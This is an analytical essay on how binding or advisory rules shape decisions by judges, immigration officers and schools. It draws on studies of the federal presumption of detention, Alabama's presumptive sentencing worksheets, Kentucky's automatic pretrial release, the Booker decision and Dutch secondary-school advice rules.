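Austin found in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates* (2017) that the charge-based presumption applied to between 42 and 45 percent of federal cases each year from 2005 to 2015. The study excluded people without legal immigration status, because courts detain them so often that any effect of the presumption would be hard to see. Austin compared defendants of similar risk using the federal Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which sorts people into five categories by their answers to 11 questions. The predicted rate of failure rises from 3 percent in category 1 to 35 percent in category 5. Failure means a missed court date, a new arrest, or a breach of release conditions serious enough for the court to revoke bond.

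*The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited* (Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, 2024) repeated the analysis for cases from 2016 to 2022. The table shows the percentage of defendants released in each study.

| PTRA category | 2005–2015, no presumption | 2005–2015, presumption | 2016–2022, no presumption | 2016–2022, presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 94 | 68 | 86 | 64 |
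| 2 | 80 | 63 | 71 | 55 |
| 3 | 57 | 50 | 49 | 43 |
| 4 | 33 | 32 | 27 | 26 |
| 5 (highest risk) | almost equal | almost equal | 14 | 16 |

The gap is widest among the people least likely to fail. This makes sense for a presumption of detention, since judges would detain most high-risk defendants anyway. A recommendation of release can change the most decisions among high-risk defendants, whom judges would otherwise rarely release.

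The gap is widest in category 1, but most of the affected people are in categories 2 and 3. If courts in 2016–2022 had released presumption defendants at the same rates as other defendants in their category, they would have released about 7,700 more people out of roughly 122,000, a difference of about 6 percentage points. About 3,500 of these people would have come from category 2, 2,400 from category 3 and 2,000 from category 1, which has fewer presumption cases. The later study's regression, which adjusts for risk score, age, sex, race, ethnicity, citizenship and district, also gives a 6-point difference, with release rates of 49 percent without the presumption and 43 percent with it.

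The presumption may not have caused all of this gap, because the charges also differ. Most category 1 defendants without the presumption faced property charges, while those with it mostly faced drug or sex charges. The law requires judges to consider the nature of the offense in every case, so they might detain more of the second group even if Congress repealed the presumption. Austin and colleagues also ran models that adjusted for offense type and found the same trend, but nearly all drug cases carry the presumption, so there are few without it to compare.

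The behavior of pretrial services officers, who advise federal judges on release, can support either reading. National policy forbids these officers to consider the presumption. In the later study, they recommended release for 94 percent of category 1 defendants not subject to the presumption and 67 percent of those subject to it, a wider gap than in the judges' decisions. The researchers conclude that officers weigh the presumption despite the policy. But officers who ignored the presumption and distrusted people charged with drug or sex offenses would produce a similar gap.

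Another test of the presumption is whether it picks out people who do worse on release. In 2016–2022, 3.4 percent of released category 1 defendants with the presumption were arrested again, against 2.7 percent of those without it, but the difference was not significant. In categories 3 and 4, released defendants with the presumption had fewer new arrests than those without it. These figures cover only people whom judges released. If judges detained the more dangerous presumption defendants, those released would look safer than the whole group. The results are still evidence against the idea that these charges are a good sign of danger, but they don't show that everyone detained under the presumption could have been released safely.

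A presumption of this kind can operate without judges seeing a score. The PTRA came into use about 25 years after the Act, and by 2024 only about 14 of the 94 federal districts included it in the bail reports that judges receive. The researchers used the score to compare cases.

The presumption is also weaker in law than the 2017 article stated. Austin and colleagues correct the article's claim that defendants must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are safe to release. The defendant has to offer only some evidence, and the government must still prove that detention is necessary.

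In 2017, a committee of the federal judiciary endorsed narrowing the presumption for drug offenses. Bills introduced in 2021 and 2023 would have done so but did not pass. Four senators introduced another, the *Smarter Pretrial Detention for Drug Charges Act of 2026*, in March 2026.

### What the drafter has to settle

Drafters should first decide which way the default points and realistically estimate how reviewers will respond to it. ICE officers accepted nearly every recommendation to detain and rejected most recommendations to release. Kentucky's judges also overrode most recommendations of lenient bail. Drafters should not assume full compliance when they forecast the effect of a default that goes against reviewers' habits. They should worry more about mistaken recommendations when the default matches those habits, because reviewers are unlikely to catch the mistakes.

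The cut-off is easier to debate if the drafter states it as a failure rate and a number of people. On the PTRA's predicted rates, a legislature that accepts one failure in five would recommend release for categories 1 to 3, and one that accepts three in ten would add category 4. The drafter should also keep enforcement priorities out of the flight-risk score, which should only predict flight. If recent arrivals are to be detained for policy reasons, the drafter should write that into the rule explicitly.

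Exclusions can greatly reduce the number of people a default covers, even if the cut-off stays the same. Between July 2012 and December 2013, ICE's tool rated 2,101 people as low risk on both scales, the only combination for which the grid recommended release. But it recommended detention without bond for 577 of them, or 27 percent, mainly because federal law required ICE to detain them. Exclusions based on charges can even remove a larger share of people with low scores than of people with high scores. In the federal data for 2016–2022, the presumption of detention covered 90 percent of category 1 defendants charged with sex offenses but only 48 percent of those in category 5. One likely reason is that the presumption covers offenses against minors, and many people charged with those have little criminal record. Before adopting an exclusion, an agency should apply it to past cases and count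 how many people it removes at each risk level.

The rule also has to provide for cases that get no recommendation. Kentucky left high-risk defendants to the judge's discretion, as before. ICE did something similar for people with what it called special vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy, serious illness or a history of torture. Officials had promised not to detain them unless the law required it, but the tool recommended release only if both risk levels were low, and otherwise left the decision to a supervisor. In Koulish and Evans's national data, ICE detained 12,321 of the 21,674 vulnerable people whose detention was not mandatory, or 57 percent. (The article gives 45 percent because it divides by all vulnerable people, including those whose detention was mandatory.) ICE could have made release the default for this group and required supervisors to justify each detention. A rule that leaves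 such cases open should name who decides them, set a deadline, and state what happens to the person if the deadline passes without a decision.

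## Deciding how binding the rule is

Kentucky's judges could refuse the 2011 recommendation of lenient bail by saying a few words on the telephone, and they usually did. A drafter who wants a more binding rule can require grounds for an override and let a higher court check them, or can take the decision away from the reviewer altogether. The best evidence on the effect of a more binding rule comes from places that made a rule stronger or weaker while changing little else, and Alabama comes closest to doing this.

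### Alabama's worksheets

Before October 2006, an Alabama judge could impose any prison term within the statutory limits for the crime. Incarceration in the state had risen by 326 percent between 1970 and 2000, and state leaders worried about judges giving similar offenders different sentences (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019, *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*). The Alabama Sentencing Commission wrote worksheets, which the legislature approved, for 26 felonies that accounted for 87 percent of felony convictions.

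A worksheet looks much like a risk checklist. The judge adds up points for the seriousness of the crime, earlier convictions, earlier terms in prison or on probation, the use of a weapon and any injury to the victim, and the total determines the recommended sentence range. The Commission based its recommendations on judges' past sentences. The total doesn't predict anything, so it is not a risk score, but the judge is in much the same position as Kentucky's judges after 2011.

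From 2006 to 2013 the rule was advisory. Judges had to state on the record that they had reviewed the worksheet, but they could then ignore it, and the Alabama Code (2009) barred appeals on the ground that they had done so. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama's New Sentencing Standards May Be Helping* (2007) reported the Commission's first results, a usage rate of about 86 percent and some 10,000 completed worksheets, which a member of the Commission's executive committee called a "strong indication of success". The usage rate is even less informative than adherence, since a judge can fill in a worksheet and then sentence exactly as before.

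On October 1, 2013, the recommendations became presumptive for most drug and property offenses, but not for burglary or drug trafficking. Judges could now depart from the range only by identifying an aggravating or mitigating factor, and departures could be appealed. The Commission's director, quoted by Corrections1, described the new rule as "in between voluntary and mandatory". In *Justice Reinvestment in Alabama*, a presentation to the state's prison reform task force, Barbee, Pelka and colleagues (2014) calculated that the presumption would cover the offenses behind 62 percent of the previous year's felony convictions.

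Freddie Clark came up for sentencing ten days after the change. He had sold an eighth of an ounce of crack cocaine to a police informant and had three earlier felony convictions. The trial judge decided that the new rule did not apply to him. Clark got 20 years under the state's habitual-offender law, plus five because the sale took place within three miles of a school and another five because it was within three miles of public housing. Under the voluntary rule, he could not have won an appeal merely because the judge had disregarded the worksheet. But in *Clark v. State* (2014), the Alabama Court of Criminal Appeals reversed the 30-year sentence and ordered a new hearing, because the presumptive standards covered everyone sentenced on or after October 1, whatever the date of the crime.

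### What happened to sentences

Edwards and colleagues analyzed 221,934 sentences that 355 Alabama judges handed down between 2002 and 2015. Relative to offenses that never had a worksheet, the average total sentence fell by six to seven months (8 to 18 percent, depending on the statistical model) after Alabama introduced voluntary worksheets, and by about 24 months (31 to 44 percent) when the worksheets became presumptive.

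An Alabama judge can pronounce a total sentence of four years but order the offender to serve only two, followed by probation. The article calls the two years to be served the imposed sentence. (One footnote gives the total in this example as two years, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article.) Imposed sentences also fell by around 30 percent under the presumptive rule, but most of the estimates for the voluntary rule are not statistically significant. Under the voluntary rule, judges may therefore have shortened the sentences they announced without much changing the time they ordered people to serve. These results give a state that mainly wants to free prison beds little reason to rely on the voluntary rule.

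The two rules also affected different judges. The researchers sorted judges into quarters by how severely they had sentenced similar offenders before 2006. The voluntary worksheets shortened imposed sentences only among the middle two quarters, while the presumptive rule shortened them in every quarter, and the most among the toughest judges. Under the presumptive rule, the gap in total sentences between the toughest and most lenient quarters narrowed by about ten months. It had not measurably narrowed under the voluntary worksheets.

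Regression to the mean probably explains little of what happened after 2013. Some judges are in the toughest quarter partly by chance, and their averages would fall later under any rule. But that fall should have appeared soon after 2006, when the toughest judges showed no significant change.

The new rule also constrained tough judges more, because more of their usual sentences fell outside the range. Going above the range was harder than going below it. In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not exceed a binding range based on facts that the judge alone has found. A jury must find any such fact beyond a reasonable doubt, unless it is an earlier conviction. To go below the range, an Alabama judge has to state a mitigating factor on the record, under the Code of Alabama (2024). A state that is more worried about its most lenient judges than its toughest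 ones should not expect the same results from copying this design.

Advisory rules appear more effective in comparisons between states. John Pfaff, in a 2006 study that Edwards and colleagues summarize, found that voluntary guidelines reduced the variation in sentence lengths by as much as 35 percent for violent crimes and 21 percent for property crimes, while binding ones reduced it by 57 and 54 percent. But states that adopt voluntary guidelines may differ from states that adopt none in other ways that affect their judges. Alabama's before-and-after comparison avoids much of this problem because most of the judges stayed the same.

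### What else changed in 2013

The Alabama comparison would be most reliable if only the force of the recommendations had changed. Edwards and colleagues write that "the same guidelines" became presumptive and that they could identify no other significant legal change. These claims deserve checking against other records, especially because the Alabama Sentencing Commission, which wrote the worksheets and supplied the data, lists one of the three authors, Joseph Colquitt, as its chairman in its *Annual Report* (2026).

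The guidelines themselves changed somewhat when they became presumptive. The statute that made them presumptive, in the Code of Alabama (2014), also ordered the Commission to modify the standards, worksheets and instructions as needed. The Commission's 2013 report, which the Alabama Court of Criminal Appeals quotes in Clark's case, says the Commission added drug offenses and amended the table of drug sentence lengths. The opinion doesn't say whether the new table recommended longer or shorter terms. If they were shorter, some of the 24 months is due to the more lenient recommendation and would have occurred, at least in part, under a voluntary rule. The estimate understates the presumption's effect if the recommended terms were longer. The quoted passage mentions no new table for property crimes, so a separate estimate for those would be more informative than the main one, which pools them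 with drug crimes.

The presumption also closed off other ways to impose a long sentence. Under the voluntary rule, a judge could choose between the worksheet and the habitual-offender law. After October 2013 the worksheet took precedence for covered offenses, and the Code of Alabama (2014) bars adding enhancement penalties to a sentence under the standards. The resulting reductions can reasonably be counted as an effect of a more binding rule, since binding a judge to one range means excluding the alternatives. But the effect would probably be smaller in a state without a harsh habitual-offender law, because there would be fewer 30-year sentences to prevent.

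The number of prison sentences was already falling before the presumption took effect. Barbee and colleagues count 6,664 between October 2011 and June 2012, then 6,260 and 5,253 in the same months of the next two years. In the last period, the first under the presumption, prison sentences for 13 common covered offenses fell by 22 percent, from 3,220 to 2,517. Barbee and colleagues attribute that fall to the guidelines. But subtracting these figures from the totals shows that all other prison sentences also fell, by 10 percent, from 3,040 to 2,736. Some of those were also for covered offenses, so 10 percent probably overstates the background trend, but a good part of the 22 percent fall might have happened anyway.

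Roughly four-fifths of the fall in prison sentences for drug possession came from a change in how judges sentenced, and the rest from fewer convictions. Convictions fell only from 2,526 to 2,376, but the share that led to prison dropped from 36 to 26 percent, and the share that led to probation rose from 42 to 50 percent. If the share sent to prison had stayed the same, about 858 people would have gone to prison in the later period, instead of 629.

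A falling caseload is less of a problem for Edwards and colleagues, who measured the length of each sentence and compared it with sentences for other offenses. They also tested whether their method would find effects where none should exist. Violent and burglary offenses kept their voluntary worksheets in 2013, and only 3 of 40 estimates for those offenses showed a significant change that year, about what chance would produce. A general shift towards leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't rule out the new drug table, which was introduced on the same day as the presumption and applied only to offenses the presumption covered.

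Prosecutors could also have responded, for example by filing charges outside the presumption. The researchers found no sign of this, but they could see only the indictment, not the original arrest. The number of prison sentences for first-degree drug manufacturing rose from 86 to 114, while the number for the second-degree offense fell from 232 to 165. Prosecutors may have filed the more serious charge more often, but chance or a change in the cases could also explain the pattern.

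The study ends in 2015, little more than two years after the presumption took effect. Kentucky's releases had fallen back within a similar period. Later data would not show whether Alabama's shorter sentences lasted, because in 2016 the state changed sentencing for all felonies in its two lowest classes. The Alabama Sentencing Commission says that in the past three years the state has given judges back some discretion, including over whether to imprison people convicted of the lowest class of felony.

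The presumptive rule very probably shortened sentences by more than the voluntary one. The drop was sudden and large, and it included judges who had not responded to the voluntary rule. But the estimate of 24 months is better understood as the effect of the whole 2013 package than of the change from "may" to "must, unless" alone.

### When federal guidelines became advisory

The federal courts, by contrast, moved from binding guidelines to advisory ones. Congress passed the law behind the federal sentencing guidelines in 1984, and for years judges had to sentence within ranges that depended partly on facts found by the judge rather than a jury. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, for much the same reasons as in *Blakely*, and made the guidelines advisory.

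If binding rules make judges sentence more alike, sentences should have varied more from judge to judge after *Booker* in 2005. Crystal Yang tested this in a 2014 study of about 400,000 defendants, covering 2000 to 2009 and all 94 federal district courts. Edwards and colleagues report the main result. Before *Booker*, a defendant who happened to get a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than roughly five judges in six) received 2.8 more months in prison than the average judge would have given. Afterwards the difference was 5.9 months.

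The courts assigned those defendants to judges at random, so the harsher judges should not have had worse cases on average. Prosecutors could still offer different plea deals once they knew who the judge was, so the judge's own choices may not account for all the extra months.

In an earlier study, Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the average difference between judges fell from about 4.9 months to 3.9 after the guidelines were first introduced. The two studies suggest that differences between judges shrank when the guidelines became binding and grew when they stopped being binding, though each study defines those differences differently.

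The federal guidelines lost their force in stages. In 2007 the Supreme Court told appeals courts to defer more to trial judges (*Gall v. United States*) and allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy (*Kimbrough v. United States*). Ryan Scott's 2010 study of the federal district court in Massachusetts found that judges' sentences diverged after *Booker*, and that the effect doubled in strength after the two later decisions. The study covers only one district, but the guidelines were labeled "advisory" throughout those years, and the 2007 decisions made it safer for judges to depart from them. A drafter therefore has to settle the standard of appeal as well as the label.

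Starr and Rehavi's 2013 study, often contrasted with this literature, used a design similar to a regression discontinuity and found little evidence that *Booker* had widened racial disparities in federal sentencing. They argued that earlier studies had covered only the judge's final decision and left out the prosecutor's choice of charges, the plea bargain and the fact-finding that came before it. The US Sentencing Commission's 2012 report had found race more strongly associated with sentence length after the 2007 decisions, and researchers at the Commission published a reply disputing Starr and Rehavi's methods.

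This disagreement is about race, whereas Yang's result is about differences between judges, so both could be right. If some judges became harsher towards everyone and others more lenient towards everyone, the differences between judges would grow while the average gap between Black and white defendants stayed the same. Alabama's results on race are also mixed. Edwards and colleagues estimate that the presumptive rule narrowed the racial gap in total drug and property sentences by about eight months, but they found weaker evidence that it narrowed the gap in imposed sentences and no significant effect of the voluntary rule. Binding rules therefore have stronger support as a remedy for inconsistency between judges than for racial disparity.

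### Kentucky releases people without a judge

In September 2013 a few Kentucky counties began to let some people out of jail without asking a judge. The program, Administrative Release, spread gradually and became mandatory across the state in January 2017. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, evaluates it. An arrested person qualified by meeting three conditions:

1. The arrest was an ordinary one, and not, for instance, a rearrest or an arrest for missing court.
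2. Every charge was on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance.
3. The person scored below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12 built from the Public Safety Assessment. Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had served time for a misdemeanor would score exactly 8 and not qualify.

Everyone who met all three conditions was released on recognizance, and everyone else went through the usual telephone call. About 21 percent of cases qualified. The list of charges excluded more cases than the risk score did, since only 34 percent of cases met the charge condition while 75 percent met the score condition. Officials wrote that list by hand, so a rule like this relies more on their judgment about crimes than on an algorithm.

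Albright compared qualifying and nonqualifying cases in the same county before and after the program began there, using 99 counties and about 137,000 cases. The table gives results for the people who qualified.

| Share of qualifying defendants who | Before the program | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Got release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 |
| Got unsecured bail | about 47% | about −30 |
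| Got money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 |
| Left jail within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 |
| Had a new arrest before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 (not significant) |

The 50-point rise is much larger than anything the 2011 recommendation achieved, but about 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have had unsecured bail. Lenient bail as a whole therefore rose by only about 21 points, which is the better figure to compare with the 13-point rise in non-financial release after House Bill 463.

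Average time in detention fell by about 42 percent, from 49 hours per person to 28. Part of the drop came simply from faster processing, because nobody had to wait for an officer to reach a judge. Albright used differences in counties' earlier bail habits to separate the people whom the program spared money bail from those it spared unsecured bail. About 47 percent of the first group left within a day who otherwise would not have, compared with only 12 percent of the second.

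Replacing unsecured bail with recognizance had almost no effect on missed court dates, perhaps because defendants doubt that the court will ever collect. Replacing money bail had a clear effect. About 12 percent of the people spared it missed court when they would otherwise have appeared. Part of that increase could come from people who would otherwise have been in jail. But by Albright's calculation, they would have had to miss court more than 70 percent of the time to explain all of it, so deposits probably do bring some people back.

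People in the qualifying group spent a combined 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. The result for new arrests is less certain than "no significant change" suggests. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, and the upper end would mean a fifth more people arrested again than before. The estimates are therefore consistent with no harm, but also with an increase that would concern some legislators.

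Albright estimates that the people the program added to recognizance were about twice as likely to miss court as those whom judges had already been releasing that way. This suggests that judges had some information about who would come back, which was lost when the program took them out of the decision. The loss was tolerable here because the charges were minor and because only 6.5 percent of the people the program moved onto recognizance missed court as a result. It would matter more with serious charges.

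Even an automatic rule can miss some cases. In the counties that joined in January 2017, the share of qualifying cases released on recognizance rose from 20 percent to 90 percent. Albright attributes most of the remaining 10 percent to limits in the data, which do not show, for example, when a warrant already carried a bail amount that sent the case to a judge. Counties that joined earlier also took time to run the program properly. There is no evidence that police or pretrial officers manipulated who qualified, or that judges became harsher towards the defendants they still saw.

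In those earlier counties the effect grew over the first few quarters, while the effects of the 2011 recommendation shrank over several years. The analysis follows each county for only about a year after it joined, and the 2011 law also seemed to be working well a year after it began. Removing the reviewer may still make the effect last longer, because reviewers can't then return to their old habits. Officials can still weaken an automatic rule by rewriting its conditions, as ICE did with its software, and Kentucky changed its own condition on the score in December 2017.

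### Discretion in Philadelphia, a fixed rule in Illinois

Philadelphia tried to reduce money bail while leaving the decision to judicial officers. Ouss and Stevenson, whose 2023 evaluation Albright uses as a benchmark, found that release on recognizance rose by 11 percentage points among the defendants covered and money bail fell by 5 points, or 15 percent. They also found that money bail had only limited effects on detention and misconduct. Kentucky's automatic program cut money bail by 63 percent among those who qualified, and there the effects on detention were large and the effects on missed court dates were clear.

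The two findings can be reconciled. Officials who keep their discretion probably give up money bail first in the cases where it matters least, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done after 2011. The automatic rule removed that choice, so it also applied to people who could not raise a few hundred dollars and people who needed the deposit as a reason to return to court. The effects of a rule that officials can override are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a binding one. If a state pilots an advisory rule and finds no increase in missed court dates, that result covers only the cases in which its judges were willing to change their decisions.

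Illinois chose a fixed rule when its Pretrial Fairness Act made it the first state to end money bail, in 2023. Activists had concluded from earlier reforms that judges would not use their discretion sparingly, and they wanted "bright-line rules" that removed the option of money bail. The Act is automatic in a narrower sense than Kentucky's program, because it bans money bail for everyone but doesn't itself release anyone, and judges can still order detention. Sims (2025), cited by Albright, found that daily jail populations fell by 16 to 18 percent, less than expected. A judge who can't use money bail to keep a defendant in jail may turn to a detention order instead, so a drafter should regulate both.

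### The changes side by side

| Place and date | Change in the rule | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 2006 | None to advisory | Most felonies | Total sentences 6 to 7 months shorter |
| Alabama, 2013 | Advisory to presumptive | Most drug and property felonies | Total sentences about 24 months shorter |
| Federal courts, from 2005 | Binding to advisory | Federal crimes | Extra time from a harsher judge up from 2.8 to 5.9 months |
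| Kentucky, 2011 | Optional score to recommendation with a minimal override burden | Low- and moderate-risk defendants | Non-financial release up 13 points among all defendants |
| Philadelphia | Reform that kept discretion | Eligible defendants | Recognizance up 11 points, money bail down 5 |
| Kentucky, 2013–2017 | Judge's decision to automatic release | Low-scoring people on minor charges | Recognizance up 50.5 points, money bail down 20.6 |

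These results cannot be compared on a single scale. They include changes in months of prison, changes in percentage points of release, and an increase in the distance between judges, which is not a change in the average. Even the two rises in recognizance, of 11 and 50 percentage points, start from different baselines and concern different defendants.

The bail reforms can at least be compared roughly by their proportional cuts in money bail. After House Bill 463 of 2011, the share of Kentucky defendants who did not get non-financial release fell from 79 percent to 66 percent, a cut of about 16 percent. Philadelphia's cut was 15 percent, and the automatic program's was 63 percent. The House Bill 463 figure includes high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, so the cut among the defendants it did cover was probably somewhat larger, though it would have to be about four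 times as large to match the automatic program's.

Some of that difference comes from the cases rather than the rule. Legislatures and courts tend to bind reviewers most firmly where a mistake would do the least harm. Alabama kept its worksheets voluntary for violent crimes, and Kentucky reserved automatic release for people facing charges like shoplifting. Most of those people were already being released within a day, and judges may have cared less about controlling those decisions. No jurisdiction in these studies imposed an automatic rule on the cases that judges most want to decide themselves, so a drafter who proposes one for serious felonies can't rely on Kentucky's estimates of days saved or court dates missed.

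## Setting the cost of an override

A drafter who has settled on a presumption still has to decide how much trouble an override should be. Judges in Kentucky only had to say a few words on the telephone, while an ICE officer who wanted to release someone against the tool's advice had to get past a supervisor. The available burdens run roughly from light to heavy:

1. A spoken reason. The reviewer says why, and perhaps somebody notes it down.
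2. A written reason on file. The reviewer has to compose something that other people can read later.
3. A supervisor's approval. The reviewer has to persuade someone who can refuse.
4. A report to an outside body. A ministry, legislature or inspectorate learns who overrode the recommendation.
5. Review by a higher court. Other judges can reverse the override in public.
6. A system that blocks the action. The software refuses the order until the reviewer takes some further step, usually calling a colleague who can release it.

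The ranking is approximate. A right of appeal that nobody uses burdens a judge less than a supervisor who reads every form, and writing a reason can take ten seconds or an hour.

### When a reviewer bothers to override

A reviewer who disagrees with a recommendation will override it if the gain she expects is larger than the cost. In symbols, she overrides when

*G* > *W* + *pR*

where *G* is how much better she thinks her own decision is, *W* is the work of overriding, *p* is the chance that somebody examines the override, and *R* is what she can expect to lose if they do. A form that nobody reads costs her only *W*. A duty to report overrides to an outside body mainly raises *p*. An appeals court can impose a large *R*, but *p* may be tiny.

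Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases and disagrees with the recommendation in 40 of them. She is right in 20 and wrong in 20. In 20 of the 40 cases her objection is weak, and she would spend at most five minutes on an override. She would spend up to half an hour in another 12 and up to two hours in the other 8. She overrides all 40 recommendations if doing so takes no time, 20 if she has to spend ten minutes writing a reason, and 8 if she has to spend 45 minutes getting a supervisor's approval.

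Whether her decisions improve depends on which objections are correct, and the table shows two possibilities. The net gain is the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones, so it compares her decisions with following every recommendation.

| Burden | Overrides | Right, if her strong objections are usually right | Net gain | Right, if her strong objections are usually wrong | Net gain |
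|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Written reason | 20 | 15 | +10 | 8 | −4 |
| Supervisor's approval | 8 | 7 | +6 | 2 | −4 |

If she feels most strongly when she is right, requiring a written reason works well, but requiring approval is too strict, because it prevents another eight good overrides to stop four bad ones. If she feels most strongly when she is wrong, both burdens make her decisions worse than no burden would. In both cases, the agency would see overrides fall from 40 to 20 with a written reason, or to 8 with approval.

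How strongly a reviewer wants to override a score can easily be a poor guide to whether the override is right. A judge who has just read about a killing by a released defendant may badly want to detain the next person charged with assault, whatever that person's record. A clerk who suspects that a missed court date in the file belongs to someone else with the same name may well be right, but may not be sure enough to spend 45 minutes on it with thirty cases waiting. A new form will also suppress more overrides in a busy office, where extra work is harder to fit in, even if the reviewers there are no worse than those elsewhere.

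To learn something about the overrides that extra work discourages, an agency can let reviewers record disagreement with a single click even when they follow the recommendation. If the cases where they disagreed but followed it turn out badly more often than the rest, the burden of overriding is probably too heavy.

### Dutch schools and the duty to raise

In the last year of Dutch primary school, when most pupils are about 12, the school gives each pupil provisional advice about which secondary track to enter. The tracks range from practical training, through several vocational levels, to the pre-university track. The pupil then takes a test that also recommends a track. This puts the school in much the same position as a judge with a risk score, although the test result isn't one. The school's advice stands if the test recommends a lower track, but if it recommends a higher one, the pupil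 becomes eligible to have the advice raised.

Until 2022–23, a school had to reconsider its advice for an eligible pupil but could leave it unchanged. Since 2023–24, it has had to raise the advice unless that would not be in the pupil's interest, and it must justify any decision not to. The table's 2024–25 results come from *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025*, which Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck (2026) compiled for the education ministry. The figures for the first two years are provisional and come from DUO, the government agency that keeps the school data, except in the bottom row, which comes entirely from the 2026 report.

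| Share of pupils | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a raise, of all tested | 34.4% | 32.2% | 28% |
| Given a raise, of those eligible | 28.7% | 75.1% | 71% |
| Given a raise, of all pupils | about 10% | 24% | 20% |

(The final figure for eligible pupils in 2023–24 is 76 percent. DUO's provisional share of all pupils was 27.6 percent, probably because it still included raises for which the test gave no grounds.)

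The duty to justify can't account for all of the 46-point increase, because the default changed at the same time. Schools could previously leave the advice unchanged by doing nothing, but now they must raise it unless they can justify not doing so. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2023-2024* describes the result as an opt-out system. The law also narrowed the acceptable grounds for not raising the advice to the pupil's own interest. A ministry that kept the old default and only asked schools to write down why they had not raised the advice should expect a smaller effect.

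Schools can also respond to the rule before it applies. According to the same monitor, provisional advice in 2023–24 was as low as in 2019–20, the first pandemic year, while final advice stayed about level. Teachers may have given more cautious provisional advice because they knew the test could only move a pupil up, in which case some of the raises only undid that caution. The change was small, though. In DUO's figures, the share of pupils advised to enter the senior general or pre-university tracks fell from 46.5 to 45.5 percent in provisional advice and rose from 48.3 to 49.4 percent in final advice.

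Many of the raises were small too. The test almost always recommends a pair of neighboring tracks, while a school may advise a single track, so a pupil whose school advised one track can become eligible for a raise with a test result only half a step higher. In 2024–25, 93 percent of pupils with provisional advice for the lowest vocational level were eligible. Most of the raises went to pupils on the vocational side, which is why Vreeken and colleagues see little change in the top tracks. According to DUO, the share of pupils with final advice for only the lowest vocational level halved in the first year, from 4.8 to 2.4 percent.

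The new test norms complicate the comparison. The share of pupils the test placed in the pre-university track fell from 16.2 to 12.3 percent in 2023–24, and the first-year monitor links the lower results to those norms. A stricter test excludes pupils who would only just have qualified under the old norms. Schools would probably have refused many of them a raise, so the rate of raises among the remaining pupils goes up even if no school behaves differently.

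But this effect cannot be very large. Of every 100 pupils tested in 2022–23, about 34 were eligible and 10 had their advice raised. Suppose stricter norms had removed from the eligible group five pupils whose advice no school would have raised, and more cautious provisional advice had added three whose advice every school would have raised. The share of eligible pupils whose advice was raised would have gone from 29 percent to about 40, still far short of 75.

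Schools are more likely to raise their advice when a pupil's test result is far above it. A pupil whose provisional advice covered two tracks has to score a whole category higher to become eligible, and in 2024–25 schools raised the advice of at least 88 percent of eligible pupils with mixed advice in or just above the vocational tracks. A convincing refusal is presumably harder to write when the gap is that large, and a wrong refusal would also do the pupil more harm.

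Compliance also varies by place, even though the legal burden is the same. Schools in the most urban areas raised 83 percent of their eligible pupils, while schools in the least urban areas raised 63 percent. Vreeken and colleagues find that this gap has narrowed since the law changed.

Over the first two years, 240 Dutch primary school locations never raised anyone. Of these, 99 had no eligible pupils, 112 had between one and four, and 29 had five or more. Those 29 are about 0.5 percent of Dutch primary schools. If each eligible pupil had a 73 percent chance of a raise, a school with one such pupil would raise nobody more than a quarter of the time, but a school with five would do so only about once in 700. Pupils at the same school are not independent of each other, so the real chance for a school with five is slightly higher. A ministry looking for schools that ignore the rule still has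 reason to visit the 29, but not most of the 240.

Schools used their right to refuse somewhat more in the second year. They declined to raise 29 of every 100 eligible pupils, up from 24, and the share of schools that raised all or a large majority of their eligible pupils fell from 58 to 50 percent. It is too early to call this a return to old habits like Kentucky's. Some of these refusals may also be good decisions, since schools now better understand what the law allows.

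### Heavier review: the Feeney Amendment

Before *Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, a judge could give a sentence below the guideline range, called a downward departure, only on limited grounds. Many departures reward defendants for cooperating with prosecutors, and these need the prosecutor's support. Other departures rose from under 7 percent of all cases in the early 1990s to 18 percent in 2001. This rise worried Congress, which passed the Feeney Amendment to discourage them. The amendment became law on April 30, 2003.

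Stith (2008) describes how the amendment discouraged departures. Appeals courts, which since 1996 had overturned a departure only for an abuse of discretion, now had to review each one afresh. The Justice Department had to either report every departure to Congress within 15 days, with the judge's name, or set up its own system for policing them. It set up its own system, under which prosecutors had to notify Washington of lenient sentences that they thought the facts and the law did not support. Officials there, not the local office, decided whether to seek an appeal. The amendment also required the US Sentencing Commission to reduce the grounds for departure, and it nearly abolished departures for certain sex crimes involving children.

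The judge's own work hardly changed, but the chance of scrutiny rose. That chance had been slight, as the government appealed only 25 downward departures nationwide in 2001, though it won more than three-quarters of those appeals.

By Stith's count, departures that the government had not sponsored fell from just under 11 percent of cases in 2001 to 5 percent in the year from October 2003. (The 18 percent that alarmed Congress included many departures to which prosecutors had agreed, often to speed up immigration cases near the border.)

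*Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior* (Freeborn and Hartmann, 2009; journal version 2010) analyzes all federal sentences from 1999 to 2004, adjusting for the offense, the district, and the defendant's criminal history and demographic characteristics. It estimates that the amendment reduced the probability of a downward departure by "5%" and lengthened the average prison sentence by two months.

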